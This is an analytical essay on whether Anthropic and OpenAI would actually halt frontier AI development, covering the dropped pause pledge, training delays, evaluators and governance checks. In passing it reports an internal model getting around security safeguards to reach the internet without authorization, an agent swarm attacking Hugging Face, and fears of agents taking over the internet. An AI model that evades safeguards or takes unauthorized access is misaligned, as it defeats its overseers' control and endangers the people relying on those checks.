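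Bias is especially dangerous here because nothing in the positioning argument ever requires a company to stop. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that moves ahead therefore gains influence over safety while adding to the danger it wants to reduce, and it can then treat the greater danger as a reason to stay ahead. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that one company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, an argument it could also make about a model ten times as dangerous.

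Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". But it is unclear what would change the company's mind. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as if safety might be extremely hard until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. Critics say it has never explained how it would tell, and note that in July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would have no way to control the technology.

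A company's promise to stop is most credible if the company says in advance what would make it stop and lets an outsider judge whether that has happened. It also helps if the company has kept earlier promises after doing so became expensive.

### Promises under pressure

#### Early assurances about the frontier

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years came away believing that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. They include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who talked to Amodei in October 2022. Branwen understood that Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and let others move first. A former executive at FTX, another early investor, reportedly had the same impression.

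Anthropic's first releases fit this description. Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already on sale. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than the best models then available. Some employees later said that staying behind the frontier had been a general aim but never an explicit commitment.

Several people independently formed the same impression, so they probably didn't all mishear. But no public document records a promise, so nobody can show that Anthropic broke one. Amodei may have described a plan that his listeners took for a commitment, or he may have changed his mind as the market changed. Either way, an investor who gave money because of the assurance was unprotected.

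#### The pledge to pause

Anthropic did put a later promise in writing, the pledge in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if safeguards were not ready. It dropped that pledge on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new versions for GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
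|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own |
| Preventing hostile governments from stealing a model | A commitment for more dangerous models | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that can automate AI research | A commitment to explain how Anthropic had made the risks acceptable | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety |
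| Reporting | Reports on particular models | In addition, a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It attributes the change to a collective action problem, much like the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

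Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but he admits that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The original exception let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Before dropping the rule, Anthropic widened the exception in the second version to cover cases where a rival was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

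Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, but came to think it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger a very costly pause. Both points are good, but the change worried Williams and Freund less than it worried others partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If informed observers already doubted the pledge, it gave people much less reason to trust the company.

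Anthropic also knew about its rivals in 2023, when it made the pledge. By 2026, the pledge was closer to requiring a sacrifice. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing alone and continuing to race, but that such a situation was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the pledge before it could be tested. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

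#### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI also dropped its cap on profits as the cap became more likely to matter. The 2019 cap cost the first investors nothing until their stakes had grown a hundredfold, so it was an easy promise for a company with no products. If a $10 million investment grew to $2 billion, for example, the cap would let the investor keep $1 billion and give the other $1 billion to the nonprofit.

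In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares, so the same investor would now keep the whole $2 billion. OpenAI had argued that it could not raise enough capital without ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept a large stake and the power to appoint the company's directors. But OpenAI had designed the cap for the case in which AI made a few investors extremely rich, and it removed the cap when investors began to take that case seriously. It had also reportedly given safety research far less computing power than it pledged in 2023.

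The companies have kept some expensive promises. Anthropic kept its limits on military uses of Claude even after the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. But those limits restricted what one customer could do, while the pledge to pause would have stopped Anthropic from building its next model.

### How much have they slowed down?

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. OpenAI says it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

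The pauses show that OpenAI will interrupt its most valuable work when something goes wrong. But they lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to continue. Stopping after a failure is also easier than stopping to prevent one, and only prevention would help against an irreversible catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down before a disaster. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much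 about the dangers from them. But he thought even one or two extra years of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to letting in the evaluators. In the November essay, he added some voluntary steps and a list of rules he wanted made law. Parekh notes that he calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

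| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants for all frontier companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Started in October 2026 | A legal requirement |
| A wait before a new model can help to improve later ones | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it |
| Slower training | A delay in starting its next model from November to January at the earliest | A ban on training or using models above certain thresholds without matching progress on safety |
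| Slower release | A pause in releasing new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Government power to block both releases and internal training |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from building models to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. This second group was about 2% of the company's more than 5,000 employees. Anthropic used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

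#### What the delays buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these steps would gain. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout AI's takeover of AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay in training the next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Even a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of AI research by only about two months. These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty.

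Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial". According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he points out that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks can use up much of one company's lead and still give the rest of the world almost no extra time. This is a strong argument, which Amodei himself makes, for binding every company at once.

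The delay has not yet shown that Anthropic would accept a large loss. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect serious damage. They may also have been reacting to rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The same month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

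Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström, a mathematician, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic can no longer stop. Waiting two weeks each time would gain

6 × 14 = 84

days. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world has to take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Anthropic would answer that a company that stops alone delays nothing if its rivals carry on. But it doesn't have to choose between 14 days and stopping. It could adopt a 30-day wait by itself, and Amodei has said that the wait may grow. If Anthropic lengthens it before rivals or the law require the same, that will be better evidence of restraint than the first 14 days.

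Another test will come in January. Anthropic says it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It will judge that progress itself, but METR's staff will be in the building and may be able to tell the public whether they agree.

### Who could make a company stop?

Anthropic's most unusual internal check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Under the company's safety policy, if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models already pose similar dangers, both the board and the trust must approve the report that explains the decision.

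The trustees are better placed to say no than executives who own shares, but they don't run the company and depend on it for most of their information. Directors chosen by the trust also have duties to shareholders. A writer quoted in *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an online discussion, observes that they "will in practice face similar incentives to the rest of the board". The trust would be more credible if the public knew of a case in which it had overruled the company's leaders.

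Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so outside shareholders can't outvote them if they decide to put safety ahead of profit, but also can't stop them if they decide to race.

A majority vote does not free the founders from financial pressure either. Anthropic can meet its huge spending commitments only if it keeps growing. It may also want to please investors whose money it will need later. In his leaked 2025 memo about Gulf investment, Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of future funding could give investors "some soft power" over the company, though he thought Anthropic could resist that influence.

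OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The dispute was not only about safety, but it showed that a board can have the legal right to remove a chief executive and still lose if the employees and the main investor side with him.

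In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, law professor Lévesque (2026) asks whether a company's legal structure affects what it does. Lévesque compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, which belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, and finds that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Lévesque's explanation is that building frontier AI takes so much capital that the companies have to keep raising it.

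"Any" is too strong, given Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon. But three very different structures have led to strikingly similar behavior. If a company's need for capital matters more than its legal form, a new kind of board is unlikely to solve the problem, and an outside body would need the power to say no.

#### Courts, evaluators and governments

Some nonprofits want a court to judge the companies' argument. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

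The suit would give the decision to someone with no stake in the answer. But a judge would have to apply a law about business conduct to the risk of extinction, which is far from its usual subject. The suit could also give executives a reason to stop warning about the risks, if plaintiffs can use those warnings as evidence against the company.

Embedded evaluators can see much more than a judge, but have less power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors to be there and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, he argues, will eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn the same as employees,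 the money will probably come from funders who are invested in Anthropic. He thinks the evaluators could end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

Karpf's main objection, written about the September essay, is that the industry should not design its own regulation, however well its leaders mean. The rules Amodei proposed in November partly meet this objection, because the government could block a model even before its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted rules to suit itself would be unlikely to ask for either.

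Lifland expects arguments over which models to block, because the science of measuring these risks is still weak. But he thinks giving a government this power would be better than "trusting the companies to accurately weigh the risks and benefits" of what they do. Elected governments make mistakes and have their own interests, including military ones, but voters can remove them, and their members don't get rich if the next model sells well.

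### Does it matter whether they mean it?

Many of the arguments about Anthropic and OpenAI are about character. Some critics in the effective altruism movement argue at length that Anthropic is untrustworthy. They cite the early assurances about the frontier, and say that Anthropic weakened its safety policy several times without openly acknowledging what it had removed. They also allege that it asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and changed this only after OpenAI was criticized for the same practice. They conclude that employees should treat Anthropic as an ordinary company in a race and demand much stronger controls.

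Each of these episodes could have an innocent explanation, but the pattern is more worrying because most of the changes gave Anthropic more freedom to grow. A company that was honestly correcting its mistakes would sometimes make its rules stricter. Anthropic has now done that with its embedded evaluators and 14-day wait, so the critics' case is weaker than it was before September 2026.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from people who have worked at these companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of "gambling with our lives". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to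 get everyone killed". Adler was reporting other people's views, which may partly reflect Anthropic's success, since whichever company leads the field is the most likely to build the first uncontrollable system. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence that he believes what he says, because he probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. These employees have seen models that outsiders haven't, and most of them would profit from a release, so their doubts deserve more weight than a rival's. But they spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues agree.

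OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back. In reply to the wider criticism, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of getting AI companies to compete on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that goes against its own interests.

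#### The case that the fear is real

Other skeptics think the warnings are a sales technique. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global way to slow AI down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa responded, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down", and said Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

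*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good reasons to reject the idea that companies invented the danger. Researchers with nothing to sell share the fear. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. People who have quit AI companies to campaign against them are at least as worried as those who stayed.

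Amodei was also worried long before he had a company to promote. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, points to a 62-page record of Amodei debating the dangers of superintelligent AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said publicly that he feared companies would race to build AI and neglect safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley says that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?"

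This is convincing evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere. Karpf, who wants Amodei to have much less power, also believes he means what he writes. But Karpf thinks the concern comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". By Alexander's account, Amodei saw in 2017 how competition could wear down a company's caution, yet he now leads a company that says competition prevents it from promising to pause alone.

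#### Sincere people can be wrong

Whether the companies' leaders are sincere is a separate question from whether their argument is sound. A company that cared only about money could still make the world safer if its products paid for useful research and a worse company would otherwise have taken its place. Frightened and well-meaning people could make the world more dangerous if their company sped up a race.

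There is even a reason to expect sincere founders to be wrong. Suppose that starting another frontier company would in fact do more harm than good, and that ten well-meaning people each consider it. Each of them studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the company would help. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89,

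or 89%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The people who decide against it stay in their old jobs, and the public hears mainly from the one who went ahead. In reality the ten would talk to each other and share some of the same mistakes, so the figure is only an illustration. But it means that a sincere founder who believes in the company's mission is what we should expect to see even if founding the company was a mistake.
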